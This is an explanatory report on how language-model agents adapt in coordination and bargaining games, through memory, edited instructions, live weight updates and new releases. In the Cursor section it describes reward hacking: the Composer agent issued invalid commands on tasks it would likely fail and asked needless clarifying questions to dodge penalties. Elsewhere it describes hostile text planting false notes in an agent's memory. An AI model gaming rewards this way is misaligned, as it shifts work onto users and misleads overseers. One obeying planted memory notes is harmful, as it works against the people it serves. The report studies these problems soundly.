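In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared this speed with that of the classical naming game, in which simple simulated agents follow fixed rules for storing and dropping names. The set-up again had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five encounters. The classical agents needed a median of 2,076 interactions, or about 173 per agent. Ten of the twelve language models tested formed conventions, six of them at 50 interactions, the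 earliest point at which the test could detect one. Those six were about 40 times faster than the classical agents.

Much of this speed came from the order of the name list and had little to do with learning. At first, every agent saw the ten names in the same order. Detailed records exist for five of the six fastest models, and in all five, each of the first twenty interactions was a match on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, those five models took 75 to 129 interactions to reach a convention, or about 6 to 11 per agent, and still settled on the same name as before. Another model agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times longer than before. Even with the shuffled lists, the models that reached a convention were 2 to 28 times faster than the classical agents.

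The copies agreed quickly partly because they already preferred the same name. This advantage may disappear when the partner is a person, who doesn't share the model's preferences.

The speed also depends on how much of the past the text includes. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave agents a memory of 2, 5 or 10 encounters and placed 16 of them in networks where each could meet only three neighbours. In networks without tight clusters, the number of names in use stopped changing after 419 rounds with a memory of 2 and 615 with a memory of 10, or about 52 and 77 encounters per agent. The longer memory slowed the agents in a familiar way, by keeping outdated encounters in the text.

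In clustered networks, longer memory had the opposite effect. Agents took 926 rounds to settle with the short memory and only 190 with the long one, because they got consistent signals from their immediate neighbours and stuck to them. But the clusters often settled on different names. In both kinds of network, longer memory left more names in use and lowered the share of successful encounters, from 99.6 to 85.2 per cent in the unclustered networks and from 94.2 to 89.1 per cent in the clustered ones. Longer memory can therefore help agents settle faster locally without helping the population agree any faster.

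### People and GPT-5 describe pictures to each other

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people and a model adapt to each other as well as they adapt to their own kind. In each round of a game, two players saw a grid of ten tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. One player, the director, described a figure, and the other, the matcher, tried to pick it out. Both then learned whether the choice was right, and they swapped roles for the next round.

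Each pair played 50 rounds, divided into five blocks, and every figure came up once per block. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the human players, plus notes on how to format its replies. The researchers did not tell the human players whether their partner was a person. They kept data from 109 participants. They also paired GPT-5 with itself.

Human pairs typically improve at such games by settling on short names for the figures. Jones and colleagues tracked this by measuring accuracy, message length, and the word overlap between each description and the pair's previous description of the same figure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

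| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Human and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, ending at about twice the human level |

Two copies of GPT-5 started badly but reached 86 per cent accuracy by the second block and 99 per cent by the fourth. Their accuracy therefore improved faster than the human pairs', but they never learned to be brief. Mixed pairs improved on all three measures, but their final accuracy was well below the human pairs' initial accuracy.

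Humans and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68 per cent of descriptions relied on analogies, such as calling a figure an ice skater. GPT-5 pairs used analogies only 5 per cent of the time and mostly listed shapes and their positions. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt.

Jones and colleagues then checked whether directors reused more words when their last description of a figure had worked. People did this with both human and AI partners, and GPT-5 did it with another copy of itself. When GPT-5 directed a human matcher, earlier success made no significant difference. The analysis was exploratory and doesn't prove that there was no effect. Still, the result suggests that a model has no single speed of in-context adaptation, since the same weights responded to success with an AI partner but apparently not with a human one.

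A second experiment tested whether GPT-5's style was the problem. The researchers wrote a new "humanlike" prompt instructing it to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. They kept 39 sessions with this prompt, 39 with the original one and 32 between people.

With the new prompt, messages in mixed pairs were about as short as those in human pairs. GPT-5 also began to reuse more words after a success, and 59 per cent of its partners believed it was human, up from 12 per cent with the original prompt. Accuracy rose slightly but remained far below that of human pairs, and word overlap did not rise significantly. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were brief, consistent and accurate. Jones and colleagues conclude that forming a convention depends on the pair and may require the partners to interpret things in similar ways from the start.

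### When the record or the instructions change

A similar experiment suggested that models are much less capable. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs match pictures of twelve baskets over four rounds. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which process images as well as text. One player was the director throughout, and both could write as many messages as they liked. The model was GPT-5.2, set to answer without a separate reasoning step.

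Human pairs improved from 80 per cent accuracy to over 90 per cent, while pairs of GPT-5.2 fell from 92 to 77 per cent. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lowest and did not improve.

The transcripts show some of the reasons. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or added new details to a description that had already worked. Some human matchers seemed to give up asking it for clarification.

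Researchers from both teams then tried to reconcile these results. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran the basket task with pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5. The software in the original basket experiment had shown each round's picture only in that round. Now it kept all earlier pictures in the context, together with the feedback and conversation from each round. Accuracy was high under every condition. The team had also corrected the code, so the pictures may not explain the whole improvement, but the result makes sense because a model can't use a picture that is no longer in its context.

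Message length depended on the instructions. With instructions to write concise but informative descriptions, both models remained wordy and shortened their messages only modestly over five rounds. With explicit instructions to shorten their descriptions from round to round, GPT-5.2 used 63 per cent fewer words and GPT-5.5 used 76 per cent fewer. The prompts also differed in other ways, including the output format, so the instruction to be brief may not explain all of the difference.

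If bargaining works similarly, the company that deploys an agent may largely determine how fast it concedes. For example, telling the agent to lower its price by 2 per cent after each refusal would set the speed exactly, while telling it to "be reasonable" might have little effect.

### Training a model to adapt in context

Training can also change how a model adapts during a conversation. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used television scripts, where characters often refer to something at length at first and more briefly later. They trained models to prefer the full version for a first mention and the short version for a repeated one. In a word-guessing game not used in training, the models shortened their messages by up to 26 per cent as the game went on, and listeners became more accurate.

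In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had two models play picture games and generated several descriptions for each target. The training favoured the shortest description the listener understood. It needed no examples of human conversation beyond those used to train the original model.

When the trained model played with human listeners, its messages became 41 per cent shorter over a game with photographs, and its success rate rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter, and success rose by 27 per cent. Rewarding success alone made messages 7 per cent longer over the game, and rewarding brevity alone made them harder to understand. In these games the model always described and the person always guessed, so the results don't show whether the model could adopt a name that a person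 proposed.

The weights in both studies stayed fixed during play. Training had changed how the models responded to a growing record, so in P(d | h, W) changing W altered the effect of h. A developer could presumably train an agent in the same way to concede earlier or later in a negotiation.

### Games in which interests conflict

The simplest game with conflicting preferences is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. This is the case where k is 0 in the payoff table from Veller and colleagues. If the players coordinate, one gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist or both give way, they get nothing.

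*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round of a repeated game. People usually learn to take turns in this game. GPT-4 coordinated better when the prompt first asked it to predict the other player's move. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a partner who adapts would concede to a player like this, as in the game of chicken.

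Later models were more flexible. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), all the models tested coordinated better over repeated rounds of the same game, but coordination dropped sharply when the prompt gave them a selfish personality.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds, with the full history in the context. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains from defecting but both do better if both cooperate, the models differed greatly in how they responded to the other player's last move:

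| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was about as responsive as a player can be, while GPT-5 Nano hardly reacted. Measured between releases, both would have the same adaptation rate, because neither model's weights changed. Affonso ran each frontier model only once per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

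In Affonso's Nash demand game, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the resource when models played each other. A model's willingness to cooperate elsewhere did not predict how much it demanded. The averages don't show whether demands changed from round to round, but they suggest that many models make fairly modest demands. Low starting demands favoured the faster side in Veller and colleagues' haggling game.

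Bin Tareaf's tests suggest that some models barely respond to payoffs even when the text states them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both normally get nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder received 40 points out of 100 for rejecting. A responder who wants more points should then reject any offer below 40.

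Only one of the twelve models, a small one trained to reason, moved its threshold to the correct level. Another accepted every offer in all 540 games, including offers of 10 points when it could have had 40. The games were one-shot, so they test responsiveness to payoffs but not learning over rounds. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and current frontier models may do much better.

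Bin Tareaf measured change over rounds in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. People usually start by contributing about half of what they have and then give less. Eight of eleven models matched the human level in the first round, but none did in the tenth. Of the eleven, seven finished by contributing more than at the start, three didn't change and one contributed less. A model can apparently match people's contributions at first and then adapt in a different direction.

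Similar final results can hide such differences. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models captured 62 per cent of the available gains in a new trading game and people captured 59 per cent, but GPT-4o and the human players behaved quite differently during play. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons between models and people, and reports that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical equilibrium.

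Models also appear to adapt to unequal positions. In the 2026 market game, agents made mutual concessions when the difference in how much they valued the good was small, but abruptly began to play the best reply to each other's choices once it was large enough. In the 2025 paper *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, 300 pairs of agents played an ultimatum game for ten rounds, and their behaviour changed in ways that resembled human experiments. None of these experiments measured how quickly a current model changes its demands against a person in a repeated Nash demand game, which would be the most direct evidence.

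### From coordination to bargaining

The coordination experiments are good evidence that a model with fixed weights can change its behaviour within one or two encounters, but much weaker evidence about which way it would move in a negotiation. In a naming game, copying the partner is also the best reply. In the ten-unit demand game, an agent that copies a demand of 6 gets nothing, while the best reply is 4. The good fit of fictitious play in naming games therefore doesn't show whether the same model would concede or retaliate.

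Switching first is also harmless in a naming game, because both names are worth the same. In bargaining, the side that switches first may lock in the smaller share. A model that switches after almost every failure would concede quickly if it treated a refused demand the same way, but instructions to get a good price could easily prevent this.

The poor results of mixed pairs apply only partly to bargaining. Players describing a tangram must both see the same thing in it, such as a dancer, but a demand for 6 units needs no interpretation, so people and models should find it easier to settle on a price than on a name for an abstract figure. Negotiations about quality, effort or what counts as a fair exception are more like the picture games, so people and models might adapt to each other more slowly in them than to their own kind.

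An agreement within a pair also differs from a bargaining convention between populations. In the naming games, agents carried their records from one partner to the next, which allowed a name to spread. An agent that begins each conversation with an empty history can't do this. It may concede to one customer within three messages and then make its original demand to the next. Its behaviour within a conversation affects what each customer earns and learns, but contributes nothing to the multiplier m from one conversation to the next.

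## Learning between conversations: stored memory, edited instructions and live weight updates

An agent can open its next negotiation differently without a new release if software has saved notes from earlier negotiations, the company that deploys it has edited its standing instructions, or further training on live use has changed its weights.

In the expression P(d | h, W), h stood for everything the model reads. Splitting it up shows where each change takes effect:

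P(d | I, M, c, W)

Here, I denotes the standing instructions, M the persistent memory (stored text that software adds to the model's input in later conversations), c the current conversation and W the weights. Only c starts empty in each new conversation.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes learning within a context, learning through storage and learning through changed weights. It adds that the last two can happen separately for each user or centrally for everyone. Whether learning is per-user or central matters for bargaining because a convention between populations needs many people to encounter the same behaviour.

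| What changes | Who shares the change | Size of a step | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for one user | That user's later conversations | From nothing to a complete reversal | Events with that user |
| Shared memory | Every conversation that reads the store | The same, but across many users | Events with any of them |
| Standing instructions | Every conversation under those instructions | As large as the company likes | The company's view of the results |
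| Weights, through live updates | Every user of that model | Usually small | Rewards based on many users' reactions |

### What agents remember, and for whom

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the three designs ChatGPT's memory has had so far. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember this". A year later, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and writes its own summary of what matters. The version launched in June 2026 also updates the summary as time passes, so a trip to Singapore planned for July is listed as a past trip once July is over.

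A note has no effect until the model reads it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system keeps only some details and searches the user's history only when past context is likely to improve the answer. The influence of an earlier encounter therefore depends on the chance that the agent records it, the chance that it retrieves the record, and how much the record then changes its behaviour. Suppose an agent records a refused offer half the time, retrieves the note in four out of five later negotiations with the same person, and demands 10 percentage points less when it does. Its average demand in later negotiations with that person falls by 4 points. An agent that records only how its user likes reports formatted has an adaptation rate of zero in bargaining.

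Users can correct or delete what ChatGPT remembers, and can open a temporary chat that adds nothing to its memory. This makes sense for an assistant that works for its user, but a shop is unlikely to give customers the same control over its sales agent's notes.

ChatGPT keeps a separate memory for each user, and users can restrict it further to a single project. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for workplace chat, instead attaches memory to the channel, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*. Anyone in a channel can read and change its memory, and public channels share theirs across the whole workspace. Each private channel has its own memory, but Claude can also read the shared memory there. If a purchasing team used such an assistant in a public channel, one person's remark that a supplier always gives way in the end could influence the advice everyone else receives.

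Companies that build their own agents can choose who shares which memories. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores of text files that a developer attaches to a session, up to eight at a time. Each store can hold 2,000 files of about 25,000 tokens each, so space is unlikely to be the constraint for a bargaining agent. A developer can use the same agent with a separate store for each customer, team or project. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a store that the whole organisation can read but agents can't change, alongside personal stores that agents can change. In a shop, the shared store might hold the pricing policy and each personal store one customer's history, so what the agent learned from one customer would never reach another.

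A bargaining partner could also exploit a store that many sessions can write to, and has an obvious motive to do so. Anthropic warns that hostile text in a conversation could get an agent to save false information, which later sessions would treat as trusted memory. If a supplier got a buyer's agent to note that "we always accept this firm's first price," the note would change every later negotiation that used it.

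### Separate stores and pooled stores

In the ten-unit game with demands of 4, 5 and 6, an agent used to equal splits lowers its demand to 4 once more than a fifth of the demands it remembers are for 6. If it keeps a separate record of its last ten deals with each customer, a customer who starts insisting on 6 can make it do so with the third such demand. If it instead pools its last 1,000 deals with 100 equally active customers, each customer accounts for only 1 per cent of the record, so it will lower its demand when more than a fifth of them start insisting on 6, but never in response to just one.

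Pooling memory across customers makes the agent's behaviour towards any one of them steadier, which is an advantage in Young's bargaining model. The agent also gains experience faster. If 1,000 customers each make one deal a month, a pooled store gains 1,000 encounters in the time each customer gains one, whereas a separate store for each customer would grow only as fast as that customer's own experience. A small minority learns faster than a majority because of the same asymmetry, but the agent's greater experience makes it adapt faster only if it acts on recent entries without waiting for a large sample.

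Separate memory stores also let members of a population change independently, which copies of a frozen model cannot do without them. One copy might learn to concede to its customer while another learns to hold out. The copies still share weights and instructions, so they start from the same point and will probably react similarly to similar histories.

Real memory stores contain selected notes, and an agent can draw a sweeping conclusion from a single deal. How it writes and revises its notes may therefore matter more than how many encounters they are based on. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Signals to Structure*, using a coordination game between two copies of GPT-5.4 mini. One copy saw one of eight objects and sent a short code, and the other had to pick the object out of four candidates. The codes had no meaning at the start, and each game lasted 200 rounds.

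In most games, each agent saw its last 20 rounds, though one set of tests varied the number from 5 to 40. Some agents also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after every round. With 25 possible codes, pairs with notebooks were right 87 per cent of the time in the last 50 rounds, against 75 per cent for pairs without. With 64 codes, pairs without notebooks did poorly whether they saw the last 5 rounds or the last 40, while a pair with notebooks reached 94 per cent seeing only the last 10. These figures are rough, since many come from a single run and none from more than three. Still, a short note about what works seems to preserve a convention better than a longer transcript.

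Senders also rewrote their notebooks constantly and sometimes assigned an established code to a different object, which made the receiver's experience useless. Talebirad and colleagues also tried a fixed list that agents could edit one entry at a time. The list was organised at first, but old and contradictory entries piled up, and accuracy ended at 53 per cent in a version with 27 codes. In the same version, agents started fastest when both could read a public table of past successes. Their accuracy in the first 50 rounds was 72 per cent, against 55 per cent with notebooks and 40 per cent with neither. A shared record evidently saves time, though a company and its customers would rarely have one.

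*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real bargaining. It gave five coding agents each their own programming task, deadline and budget of 1,000 credits, but only one machine to share. Before each turn on the machine, the agents bid for a place in the queue, could send each other private messages and then voted on the order. They had instructions to treat the bids as the main criterion.

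Agents that could remember earlier rounds made deals that extended beyond the current round. Agents using Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model traded favours in 18 per cent of rounds and formed coalitions in 27 per cent, but did neither when their memory covered only the current round. Some agents gave up a better place to keep an earlier promise, and one commented that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Older and smaller models showed little of this behaviour, so memory appears necessary but not sufficient.

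These arrangements didn't always last, and in later tasks alliances dissolved and agents sometimes ended up in bidding wars. GLM-5.3 agents with plenty of time left raised their average bid from 46 credits in the first task to 236 in the fourth. Kumar and colleagues suspect that their set-up contributed, because the reports that agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that hadn't completed the task. A routine instruction to "learn from mistakes" could likewise make a deployed bargaining agent abandon a good position after one bad week. All the agents in both experiments were language models, so neither experiment shows how people would respond to a partner with this kind of memory.

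### Editing the standing instructions

When a deployed agent keeps making the same mistake, an employee usually rewrites its prompt. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes how the employee then closes the ticket and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back. The agent may be no better on day 500 than on day one, even though its logs keep growing.

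An edit affects every conversation that starts with the new text, and it can change behaviour a great deal, as the basket-matching experiments showed. A sales agent that splits the difference on Monday can refuse all discounts on Tuesday because of one added sentence. The company can remove that sentence on Wednesday, but customers will remember Tuesday's refusals.

For payoffs to change an agent's instructions, someone has to look at the results, decide what caused them and write the edit. If a company reviews its agent's deals every Friday and adjusts the prompt, the agent in effect learns weekly, although the people in the meeting do the learning. If nobody reviews the deals, the prompt may stay the same for a year while the agent conducts a million negotiations. How fast an AI agent adapts can therefore depend on how well a human organisation keeps records and how often it meets.

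A company can also look ahead, which populations in the replicator equations cannot do. It might keep a tough instruction through several bad weeks because it expects customers to give in. This resembles throwing away the steering wheel in the game of chicken more than the usual Red King effect, because the company chooses to be slow for strategic reasons. The strategy can still fail, for example if customers can go elsewhere.

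Behaviour can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to payoffs. In 2025, xAI's model Grok 3 produced antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler. Béchard (2025), in *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, reports that xAI blamed unauthorised manipulations and promised corrections. Whatever form the manipulations took, users saw a sharp change even though xAI had not released a new model. Somebody who bargains with an agent every day can notice that it has become tougher, but usually can't tell whether the cause is a stored memory, edited instructions or new weights.

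### Live weight updates at Cursor

Online learning repeatedly updates a deployed model's weights from its live use. The best-documented example comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Its first model of this kind, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handled over 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

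0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of success and staying silent otherwise. Training reinforces whatever earned points and discourages whatever lost them. The calculation works only with reactions to the version currently in training, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Each step, including release and data collection, took one and a half to two hours. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

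If requests arrive evenly through the day, one step covers roughly 25 to 33 million of them, so a programmer who rejects every suggestion has practically no influence on the next version. Online learning on this scale can still adapt an AI system quickly to a population, because programmers as a whole can change the model several times a day.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that works as follows:

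1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor turns these responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version through tests, including its own collection of coding tasks, to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, it gives the new version to users.

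The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. In a live-user test comparing versions of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains probably built up over many cycles, with each adding very little. Users' reactions are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make any progress.

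Frequent small updates like these come much closer to the smooth movement of the replicator equations than a yearly release does. An agent bargaining under such a system could start moving towards the demand with the higher payoff within hours. In the earlier example with k = 1.5, the agent with small updates conceded first in this way.

Even Composer gets most of its ability before live updates refine it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting from Kimi K2.5, an existing open model, training it further on code and then applying reinforcement learning in simulated sessions.

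### How Composer learned to ask instead of edit

Composer's rewards came from what users did, and it learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. At first, Cursor threw out any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures.

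The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour looked sensible. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a bad edit could lose it points, but asking a question carried no such penalty. Suppose, to simplify, that a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0. If the agent has a 40 per cent chance of getting an edit right, editing earns it −0.2 points on average, so asking is better.

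Jackson and colleagues wanted the agent, Composer, to ask questions when a request was ambiguous. But because of a quirk in their reward function, Composer could always gain by asking more, however rarely it edited. Without intervention, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

The user and the agent were dividing up the difficult part of the work, though this wasn't a Nash demand game. Each unnecessary question left the user to think through a decision that the agent could have attempted. Nobody at Cursor had chosen this division of work, and no user had agreed to it. It drifted that way because the agent was updating quickly towards a reward that left out the user's effort.

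Users' reactions didn't stop the drift in time. Programmers who found the questions annoying could complain or switch to another model, but evidently this didn't outweigh the points Composer saved by not editing. If the drift had continued, users might have got used to writing longer instructions and making the risky changes themselves, and the arrangement could have become a convention. Cursor prevented this by changing the reward so that updates could continue as quickly as before without pushing the agent away from editing. A developer whose interests were less aligned with its users' might have left the reward unchanged.

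The episode also suggests that a bargaining agent trained on customer satisfaction would probably learn to give way, because refusals annoy people. If it were trained on profit per deal instead, it could learn to hold out, at least until customers began to leave. How soon it learned either behavior would depend on how often its weights were updated.

Five hours is possible only because programmers react quickly. Most give Composer feedback within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer, though clearer, as agents take on longer tasks in the background. Feedback on bargaining will often be slower still. Although a haggled price is known at once, the value of a year-long supply contract may not be clear until the year is over. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, where fewer people would share each change and each person would have more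 influence over it.

### How common live weight updates are

As of late 2026, few, if any, of the leading general-purpose models appear to be updated continually from live use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal sequence as training, freezing, evaluation and deployment. Developers may use feedback from conversations to train a later version, but the version in use does not learn from them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* makes the same point about frontier models, and S&P Global (2026) makes it about most deployed generative AI. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory as already widely used and weight changes after deployment as a subject of research.

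The Grok models may be an exception. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* reports that this model, released in February 2026, updates its capabilities every week based on real use. AIgazine describes a weekly cycle of deployment, feedback collection, learning and validation. Both accounts are second-hand and rely on promotional claims, and neither shows whether the weekly changes affect the weights or only the software and instructions around them. Even if the weights do change, a tested weekly version is closer to a very short release cycle than to Cursor's several versions a day.

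Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had acquired Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. The people who built the five-hour cycle therefore work for the developer of a leading general-purpose model. That makes wider use of that cycle more plausible, but it isn't evidence that Grok already learns this way.

Cursor's case may also be unusually easy. Programmers accept or reject a huge number of edits every day, and an edit that stays in the code was probably useful. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a poem and then leaves may be satisfied or may have given up.

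### Why most developers keep deployed weights fixed

One obstacle is that the methods are immature. Lawfare reported in early 2026 that researchers had yet to make continual learning robust enough to build into current language models. In March, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) listed some practical reasons. The servers that train a model usually can't access the environments where people use it, the feedback is mostly unstructured text, and developers can't write a new reward function for every kind of deployment.

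*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message, which often reveals what was wrong with the model's last reply. The method compares the model's original behaviour with what it would have done had it seen that message, and trains on the difference. Training on real conversations this way made the model better at following instructions without damaging its other abilities. A method like this could make a temporary concession permanent. If a customer replies that a price is too high, the agent may well offer a lower one in hindsight, and training would then make it more likely to offer that lower price from the start.

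It would also raise the question of who should get the lower price. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026) points out that a single message may call for several changes, each under different conditions, or may not justify any lasting change. A special discount for a customer who has ordered for ten years shouldn't lower the price for everyone. A personal memory store automatically limits the change to that customer, whereas with a weight update the model has to learn the limits.

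Safety is the other main reason. Testers examine a particular set of weights, and their results become less informative with every later change. The Oxford researchers give the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, such as security work, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction could gradually refuse less, even if no one attacks it. This is similar to conceding in a negotiation, where each side learns from the other's persistence. A model that updates on millions of complaints can give up a position that its developer meant to be permanent.

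New training can also overwrite old training. The same weights hold a model's abilities and its safety behaviour, so there is no simple way to change one while protecting the other. A developer can delete a bad note from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad habit from the weights. Constant change also makes it harder to establish which version caused an accident and whether the fault came from the original training or from something the model learned later. As one remedy, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before someone has to test it again. Such a limit would also restrict how far an agent could adapt to its bargaining partners between tests.

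Conversations can still affect the weights, but more slowly. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. By default, it doesn't train on content from business accounts, where many commercial negotiations would take place. Any training on chats affects a later model, and customers use the old weights until then.

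## Fine-tuning and the release of new models

Most deployed models have fixed weights until the next release. Their instructions, notes and conversations can change, but a model given the same text in March and in May would make each possible demand with the same probability. A release replaces the weights, which can change those probabilities.

### What a release changes

A developer first trains a base model on a large amount of text, then shapes its behaviour in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage for GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then gives the model prompts, scores its responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness,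 safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weighting shapes how the finished model behaves. For a bargaining agent, the weight given to its bargaining results corresponds to selection strength.

A model can change without getting a new name. In the year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it, about one every ten weeks, each with new post-training. Someone who used GPT-4o throughout that year dealt with several differently trained models.

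A release can also change how much control a company has over its agent. A company could once lower a model's temperature, which sets how random its choices are, to make an agent open with the same demand nearly every time. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature but the default, and developers should guide behaviour through the prompt instead.

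### How long each version lasts

Anthropic gives an earliest retirement date for each current Claude model. These dates appear to fall exactly one year after release, so they also show when each version came out:

| Line of models | Versions and release dates | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.6 (February 2026), 4.7 (April), 4.8 (May), 5 (July), 5.5 (September) | 70, 42, 57, 60 |
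| Claude Fable | 5 (June 2026), 5.1 (September), 5.2 (November) | 84, 69 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6 (February 2026), 5 (June), 5.5 (September) | 133, 90 |
| Claude Haiku | 4.5 (October 2025), 5.5 (October 2026) | 357 |

Opus users got a new version every 57 days on average, while Haiku users waited almost a year. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest line, which gives a company that haggles over thousands of small orders a reason to use it. The agents that do the most routine bargaining may therefore change least often.

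Going by the dates in OpenAI's model names, GPT-4.1 is from April 2025, GPT-5 from August and GPT-5.1 from November, so the intervals were about four and three months. OpenAI's retirement schedule also lists versions 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 6 and 6.1, some only in specialised variants, which suggests that releases have since become more frequent.

Old versions remain available long after their successors arrive. In early December 2026, businesses could choose among five active versions of Opus, and a sixth, Opus 4.5, was due to retire in January. Anthropic says it has deprecated most models around a year after release. Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. At OpenAI, GPT-5 is due to shut down after 16 months, and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 after 29 months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available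 models, though it gave three for GPT-4o.

How often a customer deals with new weights depends on when the company that deploys the agent switches models. One seller might switch to each new Opus within a week of its release, changing its agent's weights every two months. Another might keep one version until Anthropic retires it, so its customers would deal with the same weights for a year or more.

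Some companies fine-tune a developer's model for their own use, but these versions last no longer than the model they are built on. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new training runs. A company that relied on this service to adjust its bargaining agent will have to use instructions and notes instead, or move to another supplier.

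### How people's behaviour reaches the next version

Users can influence a model's training most directly by rating its responses. The developer can turn their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into a reward signal for the next round of post-training. At GPT-4o's pace of one update every ten weeks, a rating given just after an update would not have affected anybody's conversations for about ten weeks. Chats that a developer keeps as training data affect later conversations after a similar delay.

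Users can also influence which version a developer releases. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it. This is closer to biological selection, because the developer keeps or discards a whole version partly according to how people respond.

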